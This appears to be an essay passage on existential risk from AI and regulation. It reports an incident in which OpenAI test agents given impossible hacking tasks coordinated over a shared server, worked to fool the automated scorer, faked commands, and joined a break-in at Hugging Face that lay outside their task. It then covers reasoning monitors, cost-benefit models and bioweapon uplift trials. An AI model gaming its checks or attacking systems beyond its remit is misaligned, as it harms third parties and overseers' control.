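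Other participants argue that a company that sees a model misbehave usually trains that behaviour away. The next model then has a better record, but the training may have removed only the symptom. Methods that work well at a small scale can also stop working at a larger one. The alignment researcher agrees that people might explain failures away and still end up with a very bad outcome, and accepts that the whole reply depends on future systems being scaled-up versions of current ones.

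The steps between models also have to be small, but the jump from one OpenAI model to the next on AISI's hardest simulated network was large. Experience with the weaker model could not show how a model would behave once it had control of the network.

### What happened at Hugging Face

OpenAI's accident of July 2026 is the most informative case so far, because capable models had a real opportunity to cause harm. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI studying it. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they found in about 1,300 records of individual agents. The records were so long that the investigators had to rely on AI models to read much of them, and these models sometimes made mistakes.

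OpenAI ran a hacking test called ExploitGym. Each agent received a piece of software with a known weakness and had to use that weakness to retrieve hidden data, called a flag. The instructions ruled out other methods. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents with the filters that normally block hacking turned off, and it intended each agent to work alone, without the internet. ExploitGym's creators estimated that about 30 to 40% of the tasks could not be done in the intended way.

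Agents with impossible tasks started looking for ways to cheat. About 1,200 of them found they could leave messages for one another on a server that supplied software, and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They soon worked out how to produce the flag for any task. But they had read the paper describing the test, and their written reasoning shows that they expected an automated scorer to check how they had got the flag, so they tried to learn how the scorer worked in order to fool it. About 700 agents joined a break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to look for clues.

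The break-in was pointless, since OpenAI's version of the test had no such check and the agents could have just submitted their flags. Many of them had recognised that attacking another company was outside their task. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board when the attack began joined in anyway. OpenAI found some that refused, including one that called the attack "clearly unethical" in its reasoning.

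The agents did little damage compared with the access they gained. They obtained administrator-level control of several groups of Hugging Face's computers and copied a limited amount of private data. Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that most of the 17,600 recorded actions failed, and that the agents sent every destructive cloud command in a mode that only simulates the result. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with its public models or datasets. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* states that OpenAI's customer data and products were unaffected.

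Luck may have helped, since many agents, including the main organisers of the attack, stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, and Wijk and colleagues do not know why. Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day. OpenAI's security alert came only on 19 July, after agents had spent most of a week working their way into its internal systems.

About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released to the public that same month. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model would try to compromise computer systems during ExploitGym, and found that the instructions and software around its public products could reduce the rate more than a hundredfold. A model's record in public use may therefore be very weak evidence of how it behaves without those protections.

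The agents were not carrying out a treacherous turn. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, says they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. About 7% of the records contained faked commands, but these were small, easily spotted experiments meant to fool the scorer. Even so, the faked commands appeared in the same records that human investigators read. Cotra, in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, argues that the agents could easily have been stealthier if they had been trying to fool people, and doubts that the next warning will be so clear.

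### Two readings of the incident

Amodei accepts that nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but thinks this is the wrong thing to look at, because a more capable group of agents with similar misalignment could have caused a catastrophe. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over the whole internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Similar but milder incidents have happened at other companies, including Anthropic.

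The weakest point of this reading is the assumption that misalignment stays fixed while ability grows. OpenAI has since begun training its models to stop when a task is impossible and to distrust instructions from unauthorised agents. If that works, the next group of agents will be less misaligned. The damage Amodei describes would also be enormous but not existential, so the incident supports a forecast of catastrophe more directly than one of extinction.

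Others see the incident as an engineering failure. In AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test*, Heidy Khlaaf, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, says basic engineering practice could have prevented it. Khlaaf thinks talk of autonomous models lets OpenAI avoid responsibility while making its products look powerful. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, Haldar points out that agents should never be able to alter the records of their own actions and that ordinary network monitoring should have caught the traffic.

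OpenAI's findings support much of this. The company already had monitors that read its models' reasoning for signs of trouble, but it had not applied them to these tests. It calculates that its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI now requires such monitoring whenever it trains or tests a tool-using model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and it has put its largest planned reward-based training run on hold. On this view, the company learned a valuable lesson from a contained accident that did little harm.

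Bad engineering explains how the agents got out, but not why hundreds of them attacked a company that had nothing to do with their task. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), researchers say that better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents improve. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies. OpenAI could also probably have found out earlier what its agents were doing. In late May, one of its teams noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet. When the agents' activity crashed the server in early July, the company repaired it and resumed testing without understanding what the agents had been doing.

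Amodei's and Khlaaf's readings differ on how much more likely such an incident would be if later models were going to be catastrophic than if they were not. By Bayes' theorem, if it would be twice as likely, an initial 20% probability that later models will be catastrophic rises to about 33%. If careless engineering would produce the same incident equally often in both cases, the probability stays at 20%. Amodei's reading implies a ratio well above one, and Khlaaf's implies a ratio close to one. The joint behaviour of so many agents makes a ratio of exactly one hard to believe, but a single incident is not enough to estimate how large the ratio is.

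### What would have to be true

A review on the website Lawfare calls the thesis of Yudkowsky and Soares's book unproven and lists three questions the book leaves open: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system. The value of present good behaviour as evidence about later models depends mostly on the last question.

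Yudkowsky and Soares are right only if some future system gets a realistic chance to take over, and that chance changes its behaviour in a way that smaller temptations did not reveal. It must also be true that the methods that kept earlier models in line then fail, and that nobody can detect the change in time by examining the system's internals. Earlier failures may still occur, as long as fixing them does not also prevent this later failure.

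The gradualists' argument requires each model to resemble the next closely enough for lessons to carry over. Bad aims must also become visible while the harm they cause is still survivable, which means that models must become dangerous before they become good at hiding it. Developers must then find and remove the cause of each failure before the next generation arrives, which leaves little time if new generations come every few months. OpenAI took about seven weeks from the first sighting of the message board to understand what its agents had done.

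The second premise is much weaker than what Yudkowsky and Soares claim. It requires only that good behaviour be weak evidence about later models, which it clearly is when the models lacked the ability or opportunity to do harm. The premise only partly applies to the most capable models of 2026, because they have sometimes misbehaved. Testing whether the fixes hold would give better evidence about their successors. If the next generation of agents, given impossible tasks and a way out, stops and reports the problem even without the protections of a public product, that will be strong evidence for the gradualists' position. Good behaviour will be very weak evidence if the agents behave well only when they can tell that someone is watching.

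## From a small chance of extinction to a case for restriction

Somebody could accept that later models might be able to end humanity, and take little comfort from the good behaviour of present ones, yet still doubt that the danger justifies giving anything up. Settling that doubt takes a rule for deciding under risk. The usual rule is to compare expected values, which means multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and choosing the course with the best total. By this rule a restriction is worthwhile if

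Δp × L > C

where Δp is the amount by which the restriction lowers the probability of catastrophe, L is the loss if the catastrophe happens, and C is the cost of the restriction, including any benefits it delays or prevents. What counts is the reduction in the risk, so a 10% chance of extinction is no argument for a law that would leave the chance at 10%.

### Counting only people now alive

Governments already put a price on small reductions in the risk of death. US agencies value a life saved at roughly $10 million, inferred mainly from the extra pay that workers demand for dangerous jobs. At that price, lowering a person's risk of death by 0.1 percentage points is worth $10,000. A restriction that lowered the chance of extinction by that much would pass a cost-benefit test if it cost each American less than $10,000 in total, about 12% of one year's output per person.

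In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley make a fuller case for a package of measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people, out of a world population below 9 billion. Lowering its probability by 0.1 percentage points over a decade would save at least 181,500 American lives on average. They value each life at $7 million, the low end of the official range, which gives a benefit of $1.27 trillion. Because the catastrophe might be ten years away, they discount this at 7% a year, which reduces it to $646 billion. The package would cost less than $400 billion, so its benefits would still exceed its cost. On assumptions they find more reasonable, the benefits are over 20 times the cost.

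This argument supports spending money but does not show that restricting AI is worthwhile. Only about $10 billion of the package would go to AI, for research on safety and governance. Shulman and Thornley list paying researchers not to develop risky technologies among the measures that could impose extreme burdens on people now alive. The 0.1-percentage-point reduction in risk is also their judgement. They think it plausible that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of the possible worlds that fit the present evidence.

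### Counting future generations

Extinction would also prevent the lives of everyone who would have been born later. How much this adds to the loss depends on how long humanity would otherwise have lasted. Suppose the population stays constant and each later century carries the same risk of extinction, r. If humanity survives this century, it will last 1/r centuries on average, counting this one. The table shows the value, in centuries of human life, of lowering this century's risk by one percentage point.

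| Risk in each later century | Expected future if humanity survives this century | Value of lowering this century's risk by one point |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 centuries | 0.05 centuries |
| 1% | 100 centuries | 1 century |
| 0.1% | 1,000 centuries | 10 centuries |
| 0.01% | 10,000 centuries | 100 centuries |

The same reduction is worth 2,000 times more in the last row than in the first, entirely because of an assumption about future centuries, which nobody can observe.

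The philosopher David Thorstad builds an objection on this in *High risk, low reward*. He argues that believing existential risk is high conflicts with believing that reducing it is astronomically valuable, though many people believe both. If every century is very dangerous, a humanity that survives one catastrophe will probably soon meet another. In the simplest model, halving this century's risk is worth half a century of human life, whether the risk falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%. Assuming that later centuries will be better than this one strengthens the case for reducing risk, but it does so most when risk is low. If the value of a century grows steadily over time, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth as much as 50 centuries like the present one when the risk is 0.2% per century, but only half a century when it is 20%.

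Reducing this century's risk is worth much more if humanity is living through a short "time of perils", after which the risk will fall and stay low. If the risk is 20% a century for two centuries and 0.1% after that, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth 16 centuries of human survival. That falls to 2.8 centuries if the dangerous period lasts ten centuries, and to 0.1 if it lasts fifty. Thorstad compares a person who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of a weekend with one who faces that chance every day for a year. The first should spend a great deal on surviving the weekend, while the second will almost certainly die anyway and would do better to enjoy the time left.

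Thorstad finds the usual arguments for a short time of perils weak, but sets aside the argument that AI itself could end it, for instance by helping to manage every other risk. One reader of Harris's summary of the paper objected that most people who believe in a time of perils do so mainly for this reason. Uncertainty about the future also helps Thorstad's opponents. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead's view that it would be overconfident to think it very unlikely that humans will survive for a billion years. Even a modest chance of lasting safety greatly increases the value of reducing risk now. If there is a 10% chance that the later risk falls to 0.1% a century and a 90% chance that it stays at 20%, the expected future is about 105 centuries. Lowering this century's risk by one percentage point is then worth about one century,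 compared with 0.05 centuries if the later risk were certain to stay at 20%.

Thorstad's result weakens only the argument from future generations and does not change the loss to people now alive. An elected government would find that argument hard to use anyway. Shulman and Thornley point out that it would justify extreme sacrifices today for tiny reductions in risk, and that a government that demanded such sacrifices would lose the support of most of its citizens.

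### How much risk faster growth is worth

Restricting AI could mean giving up benefits far larger than the cost of a research programme. The Stanford economist Charles Jones has modelled this trade-off. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, a working paper that a journal published the following year, starts with a society that can run a powerful AI for as many years as it likes. Each year of use makes consumption grow at a rate g but carries a probability δ of killing everyone. After T years consumption has grown by a factor of e^(gT), and the chance that humanity is still alive is e^(−δT). Another year of use is worthwhile as long as

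v(c) < g/δ

where v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. For an average American it is about 6, since a year of life is valued at about $250,000 and annual consumption is about $40,000. The value rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose by dying and less need of further wealth. At some point it reaches g/δ, and the society should stop.

Suppose the AI produces 10% growth a year at a 1% annual risk of extinction, so that g/δ is 10. The right time to stop depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with γ. If γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing, and consumption has to grow 55-fold before v rises from 6 to 10. The society therefore uses the AI for 40 years and accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction over that time.

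If γ is 2, extra consumption loses its value much faster. Wellbeing in the model is then 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption as a multiple of today's. It is 6 now and cannot rise above 7, however much consumption grows. The value of a year of life is 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when consumption has risen by only 57%. The society stops at that point, after four and a half years and a 4% risk. If the annual risk is 2% instead of 1%, g/δ is 5, which is below today's value of 6 for a year of life, so the average American should not want to start, whether γ is 1 or higher. Jones says both risk figures are made up for illustration.

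In Jones's second model, the society faces a single gamble. If it adopts the AI, everyone may die at once. If they survive, growth rises from 2% to 10% a year or, in the most extreme case, consumption immediately becomes infinite. The AI may also halve the death rate, which would raise life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The table shows the largest extinction risk worth accepting in each case.

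| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93.4% | 57.2% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

Infinite consumption would raise the wellbeing of someone who would otherwise stay at today's standard of living from 6 to 7, so they would accept a one-in-seven risk for it. But ordinary growth of 2% a year would bring half of that gain anyway, once future years are discounted, and this halves the acceptable risk to 7.1%. Longer lives raise the acceptable risk far more than riches do, because extra years of life don't lose their value the way extra dollars do.

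Giving more weight to the distant future pushes the acceptable risk towards zero if AI does not lengthen lives. If AI does lengthen them, the acceptable risk rises above 90% in one of Jones's examples, because all later generations would live longer too. That result is a reason to be cautious about the model, which treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population. Jones notes that many people instinctively reject this, and that taking their instincts seriously could lower the acceptable risks.

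*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate of existential risk from AI was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question. With γ at 2, a 10% risk is too high if AI will only make people rich, but acceptable if it will also double their lifespans. Two people who agree about the risk could therefore disagree about a permanent ban because they expect different medical benefits from AI. A temporary restriction is easier to justify because it delays the benefits instead of giving them up. Jones accepts that it may be best to wait while safety work lowers the risk, a possibility that Bostrom examined in a 2026 model of timing.

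### How much to spend on lowering the risk

Jones's 2025 paper assumes that AI will be built and asks how much a society should spend on making it safer. Jones begins with Covid-19, when Americans gave up about 4% of GDP in lost economic activity in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. Many experts think that the risk from AI is at least that large. In the model, the best share of income to spend, s, satisfies

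s/(1 − s) = η × δ × V

where η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, δ is the risk, and V is the value of a person's remaining life in years of consumption, about 180 for an average American. Jones's deliberately low values for η and δ, 0.01 and 1%, give a spending share of about 1.8% of GDP.

The full model gives much larger figures. It assumes a baseline 1% risk of extinction, which arrives after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of this risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. On these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. That share counts only people now alive, and counting one future generation as well raises it to 29.5%.

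Nobody knows the right values, so Jones ran the model 10 million times with different ones, including extinction risks from 0 to 2%. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP, but in a third of the runs it was zero. In most of those runs, the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it. If the baseline risk is 0.1% instead of 1%, for example, the best amount is zero. The average therefore depends heavily on Jones's assumptions about how much a given sum would reduce the risk, which nobody has measured.

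Output lost to a restriction can be treated as spending in this sense, as Jones treats output lost in the pandemic. A restriction then has to pass the same test as a research grant, and if research would lower the risk more cheaply, the restriction may fail even when the risk is serious.

### Precaution and its own worst cases

Calculations like these need probabilities, whereas precautionary principles are meant to guide decisions when the science is unsettled. The Rio Declaration of 1992 contains a weak version, which says that where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, governments should not use a "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures (quoted in *Precautionary Principles*, Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy). The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, a critic of stronger versions, finds this one sensible (*The Paralyzing Principle*,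 2002). Applied to AI, it would rule out opposing compulsory testing solely because nobody had proved the danger. It would not settle how strict the tests should be, because they would still have to be cost-effective.

The 1998 Wingspread statement, a strong version of the precautionary principle agreed by scientists, lawyers and activists, calls for precautions whenever an activity threatens health or the environment, even before anyone has fully established cause and effect. Some strong versions also require the people proposing an activity to prove that it is safe, much as the existential-risk view would require of AI developers.

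Sunstein mainly objects that precautions create risks of their own. Releasing a powerful model might lead to catastrophe, but so might restricting it, if the restriction lets a less careful developer take the lead or leaves people without a tool that would have stopped a pandemic. A principle that forbids every option that might cause serious harm therefore forbids both releasing the model and restricting it. Sunstein thinks people find the strong principle helpful only because they notice some risks and overlook the rest.

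Sunstein (2006), in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, proposes a narrower rule for the worst dangers. He argues that special precautions make sense when catastrophe is possible, partly because people sometimes fail to appreciate how much a catastrophic loss matters even when its probability is low. Politicians also tend to delay when the costs of acting come now and the benefits come much later. When nobody can assign probabilities, regulators may do well to follow maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad.

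The philosopher Stephen Gardiner limits maximin to cases that meet three conditions adapted from John Rawls. Decision-makers must lack reliable probabilities, some options must have unacceptable outcomes, and decision-makers must care fairly little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees. Gardiner adds that they should consider only realistic outcomes, so that nobody can block a project by inventing a disaster. The condition about gains is the hardest to meet for advanced AI. A comfortable and healthy person might care little about extra economic growth, but somebody with an incurable disease has good reason to care about a cure.

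Maximin also gives little guidance if extinction is possible with or without a restriction. If a restriction could let a reckless developer build the fatal system first, the two worst cases are equally bad. The choice then depends on which is more likely, which requires the probabilities that maximin was supposed to avoid using.

### Tolerable risk and consent

Another approach limits the risk that anyone may impose on others. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi driver who offers to save five minutes by jumping an opening drawbridge, with a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would refuse. A new AI model could do far more good than saving five minutes, but it could also kill far more people. The driver also asks the passengers first, whereas AI companies have not asked the people they may be endangering.

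The computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses the term "Faust parameter" for the highest chance of extinction that a person would accept for the sake of advanced AI. His own is 2%, and he argues that AI might save people from the many other things that threaten humanity. Häggström gives no figure for his own limit, but he puts the present risk in double-digit percentages, well above any limit he would accept. He thinks developers should have to show that the risk is small before they deploy a model.

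Häggström also warns against applying such a limit to one model at a time. If each release carried a separate 2% risk, humanity would have less than an even chance of surviving 35 releases. A tolerable-risk rule for AI would therefore have to cover the whole industry over a period of years, and somebody would have to divide the permitted risk among competing companies.

Requiring everyone's consent would not work either. Informed consent in medicine lets each patient refuse, but if every person on Earth could refuse a new technology, almost nothing that affects many people could go ahead. Häggström asks instead for collective consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. In August 2025, he wrote that he saw neither condition being met.

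A vote would have to settle real differences of interest. In Jones's first model, poorer people have more to gain from growth and should accept more risk. With γ at 2 and an annual extinction risk of 2%, an average American should refuse to use the AI at all, but somebody who consumes half as much should want to start using it. A restriction that suits the citizens of a rich country might therefore harm people in poor countries who would have chosen differently, and who have consented to neither the restriction nor the risk.

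### Whether the probabilities are good enough to use

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the probability estimates in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only a few ways. An insurer can count past accidents, but there have been no comparable cases of extinction by AI. An astronomer can calculate the risk from asteroids because the physics is well understood, but nobody has a similar theory of AI. That leaves personal judgement, and people's judgements differ widely. In a 2022 tournament held by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median estimate for extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among people with a strong forecasting record.

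A good record on other questions is weak evidence of how well someone judges very rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who are perfect, except that one never gives a probability below 1%. Under a common scoring rule, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to show which was better. They also suspect that estimates of extinction risk are too high, since people who worry about AI are more likely to join the field or take up forecasting. Finally, they argue that a government should not restrict people's freedom because of a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject.

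One reader of the essay replied that uncertainty applies to both sides, since Narayanan and Kapoor themselves forecast that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. They answer that the burden of proof lies with those who want to limit freedom. This is a reasonable principle for a costly measure such as a ban on open-weight models, but it has less force against a cheap one. If a life is valued at $10 million, a restriction that cost each American $100 would need to lower each person's risk of death by only one in 100,000 to be worthwhile. A government that rejected such a restriction would also be relying on a judgment about the probabilities, even if it didn't state one.

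Precise estimates are also unnecessary if the case for restriction holds over a wide range of them. If the forecasters' 0.38% is right, the $100 restriction would have to remove only about 1/380 of the risk to justify its cost, or somewhat more if much of the danger lies decades ahead, when many people now alive will have died of other causes. At the same 0.38%, a restriction that cost $10,000 a person would have to remove about a quarter of the risk, and it would matter a great deal whether the risk was 0.38% or 3%.

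Another reader objected, perhaps more seriously, that a government judging a policy needs to know how much it would change the risk, which an overall probability of extinction does not show. Companies already try to make their models controllable, because customers want products that follow instructions, so it is hard to define the risk without any safety measures. Forecasters could help by estimating the risk twice, once with a particular law and once without it. Both estimates would still be personal judgements, but the difference between them would be an estimate of Δp, the change in risk from that law.

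### Tiny probabilities of vast losses

Expected-value reasoning can also go wrong when a very small probability is multiplied by a very large loss. The standard example is Pascal's wager, the argument that even a slight chance of infinite happiness in heaven justifies believing in God. Häggström shows how easily calculations of AI risk lead to similar results. If a model has a one-in-a-million chance of killing all 8 billion people, it would kill 8,000 people on average. If the calculation includes the 10^16 future people in one of Bostrom's estimates, the average rises to 10 billion. With the largest estimates of the future population, even a chance of one in 10^30 means trillions of deaths on average, and avoiding every risk of that size would rule out ordinary acts such as crossing the street.

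The usual reply is that the estimates for AI are nowhere near that small, since the researchers' medians were 5% and 10%. Narayanan and Kapoor object that surveys like this may attract the people who worry most. But even the sceptics' 0.12% in the Forecasting Research Institute's later study is about the same as an American's risk of dying in a road accident over a decade, and the case for wearing seat belts doesn't depend on Pascal's wager.

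A single law, however, might reduce the risk only slightly, even if the risk is large. Suppose a testing requirement in one country lowered the chance of extinction by one in a million. If we count only the 330 million people in the United States, the law would save 330 lives on average, worth about $3.3 billion. That sum can sensibly be weighed against the cost of the tests, and it might or might not exceed it. If the calculation included 10^16 future people, the same law would seem worth almost any price, however unsure everyone was that it worked.

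## The case for regulating present harms and misuse first

Legislatures have limited time, so a bill on future models competes with other bills. Many critics of existential-risk arguments think the law should deal first with fraud, discrimination, surveillance, lost jobs and the criminal use of models that people already have. Their reasons differ. Some think that talk of extinction distracts from these harms. Others would restrict a model only if evidence shows that it adds to what people can already do. Still others would rather strengthen society's defences than limit the models.

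### The distraction argument

In May 2023, leading scientists and company heads signed a statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, an essay by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, replied that making extinction a priority would take effort away from privacy, cybersecurity, biased decisions and the effects of AI on workers. It argues that governments can pass only so many laws a year, funders have limited money, and people take cues from one another about what to worry about. The essay compares extinction from AI to asteroid strikes, which could also end humanity but on which the world spends little. It supports continuing some research on extinction and objects only to ranking the risk so high.

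Those who would regulate present harms first also think it is safe to wait. AI depends on people for power, chips and cables, and could do without people only if mining, shipping and manufacturing were all automated. Each step towards that would give people a chance to intervene. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, doubt that these chances would help once a superintelligence existed, because it could make money on financial markets or persuade people to help it. If they are right, the important decisions have to be made before anyone builds one.

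In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), the AI researcher and industry critic Timnit Gebru says that technology leaders present faulty, unreliable systems as superintelligent and lobby for self-regulation to avoid liability under existing laws. She calls this regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. The sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender made a similar case in *Scientific American* in 2023. In *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, Lennard (2026) also names data centres and AI weapons as neglected problems.

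Some people on the political left reject this suspicion. In *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk*, Phillips (2026) argues that companies do exaggerate but that the dangers are real too. Phillips points to a bill planned by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, which would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced research until the United States had a strict safety regime. A company that wanted only to regulate itself would gain nothing from such a law. It might still welcome a milder one, such as a licence that smaller rivals could not afford. Gebru's suspicion is therefore worth testing against each bill, but a warning can be true even if a company profits from it.

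### Whether the distraction is real

Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the argument in two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk has four effects:

- It increases hype and investment.
- It lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation.
- It leads companies to turn public discussion towards future risks.
- It leads politicians to concentrate on future AI in their bills.

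The second premise is that, if talk of existential risk has these effects, it distracts from present harms. Swoboda and colleagues ask whether each effect exists, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it would distract from present harms. Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold from its 2022 level, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation than talk of extinction. AI executives are prominent in policy debates, but so were tobacco and energy executives, who usually played risks down. In 2024 California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk, which is the opposite of what we would expect if the argument were correct.

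Swoboda and colleagues accept that some trade-offs are real. For example, removing bias and abuse from training data might do nothing to prevent extinction. Their evidence on legislation is out of date, because politicians now write bills about future AI. State laws on frontier models are in force and stricter bills are before Congress, although this does not show that politicians have neglected other bills as a result. Swoboda and colleagues also cite steady or growing public interest in AI ethics, measured by Google searches. But interest in AI as a whole was growing fast, so ethics could have made up a smaller share of AI searches even if the number of searches about it rose. Readers who consider authors' interests when judging arguments may want to know that Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which published a 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development.

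Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the effect on the public. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people and registered their hypotheses in advance. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five news headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants in the first experiment then rated what AI was capable of causing. Those in the second rated how likely various outcomes were within ten years and how much they would matter, and those in the third gave all three ratings.

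The table shows how much the existential-risk headlines changed the average rating. An asterisk marks results that remained statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses they tested.

| What participants rated | Scale | First study | Second study | Third study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 to 5 | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
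| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 to 5 | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 1 to 10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harms | 1 to 10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The only sign of distraction is the fall of 0.42 points in the second study, which narrowly missed significance after the correction (P = 0.051) and did not recur in the larger third study. Participants in the third study also rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so, regardless of which headlines they had read.

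These results count against the idea that frightening headlines make people forget about bias or fraud, but they don't test the claim that Richards and colleagues care about most. It is easier for a person to worry about two problems at once than for a committee to draft two bills, and five headlines are little exposure compared with years of lobbying and news coverage. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, likewise concludes that the experiments don't settle what happens to institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention. To find out, researchers would have to track budgets, staff and legislation over several years.

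Britain's House of Lords did not rule out an AI catastrophe, but it concluded that fears for human survival were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from cyberattacks, child abuse material, terrorist content and disinformation. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, which reports this conclusion, objects that the usual lists of immediate harms also neglect the global South.

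Experts' worries are widely spread as well. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts which three of 24 risks most concerned them for the years to 2030. The most common choice was weapons and cyberattacks (26.8%), followed by the centralisation of power (23.5%) and disinformation (22.1%). If everyone had chosen at random, each risk would have received 12.5%, so even the top concern was chosen only about twice as often as it would have been by chance.

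### Marginal risk and biological weapons

People who would restrict a model only for its marginal risk need to know how much it adds, which is harder to show than that it can do something dangerous. Suppose that N people try to cause some harm H, that each has a chance q₀ of succeeding with existing tools, and that the model raises this chance to q₁. The added harm is then, on average,

N × (q₁ − q₀) × H

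Many alarming demonstrations do not measure an attacker's chance of success either with an AI system or without one. Swoboda and colleagues recount a 2022 experiment in which researchers had an AI system designed to find medicines generate thousands of potential chemical weapons. The experiment had no comparison group, so it could not show how much more an attacker would achieve with the system than without it.

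Researchers studying biological weapons try to measure that difference, which they call uplift. They randomly divide volunteers into two groups, give both the same task and let both use the internet. One group also gets an AI model, often a version without the usual refusals, since otherwise the study would partly measure how well the refusals work. Experts then score the results, ideally without knowing which group produced them.

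Early trials found that AI models gave participants little extra help. In January 2024, OpenAI reported on a trial with 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Access to GPT-4 raised the biologists' accuracy scores by 0.88 points out of 10 and the students' by 0.25 points, but neither difference was statistically significant. The same month, the RAND Corporation, a research institute, published a study in which teams planned attacks with or without AI models. It found no significant difference in how workable the plans were.

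In 2025 trials, AI models appeared to help more with planning than with laboratory work. Anthropic ran a small planning trial before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May. Participants with the model scored about 2.5 times as high as those with only the internet, and Anthropic released the model under stricter safeguards because it could not rule out the need for them. That summer, the research group Active Site had 153 novices attempt a series of laboratory tasks. Of those with AI models, 5.2% completed the core series, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet, though the AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. A later analysis estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

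The laboratory trial gives limited reassurance about novices using the models of mid-2025, because only four or five people in each group finished the series. With so few successes, a trial of this size is likely to detect an effect only if the model at least triples the completion rate. On a typical task, the model could plausibly have slightly lowered the success rate or doubled it. The trial also did not test trained biologists, who might get more out of the same models, or the models of late 2026, which are much stronger.

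The result also depends on what counts as an existing tool. If each new model makes success 10% more likely than the one before, ten releases make it about 2.6 times as likely. A regulator could avoid missing this cumulative increase by always comparing new models with the tools of a fixed year. But a fixed comparison would hide the fact that restricting a model achieves little when an equally dangerous one is already freely available.

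Evidence that people attempt such misuse is relevant to N, not to uplift. The Associated Press reported in September 2026 that Anthropic had blocked attempts to use its models for cyberattacks, surveillance and research that could have led to biological weapons. Nobody knows how far the people behind that research would have got with or without the model's help.

### Resilience instead of limits on models

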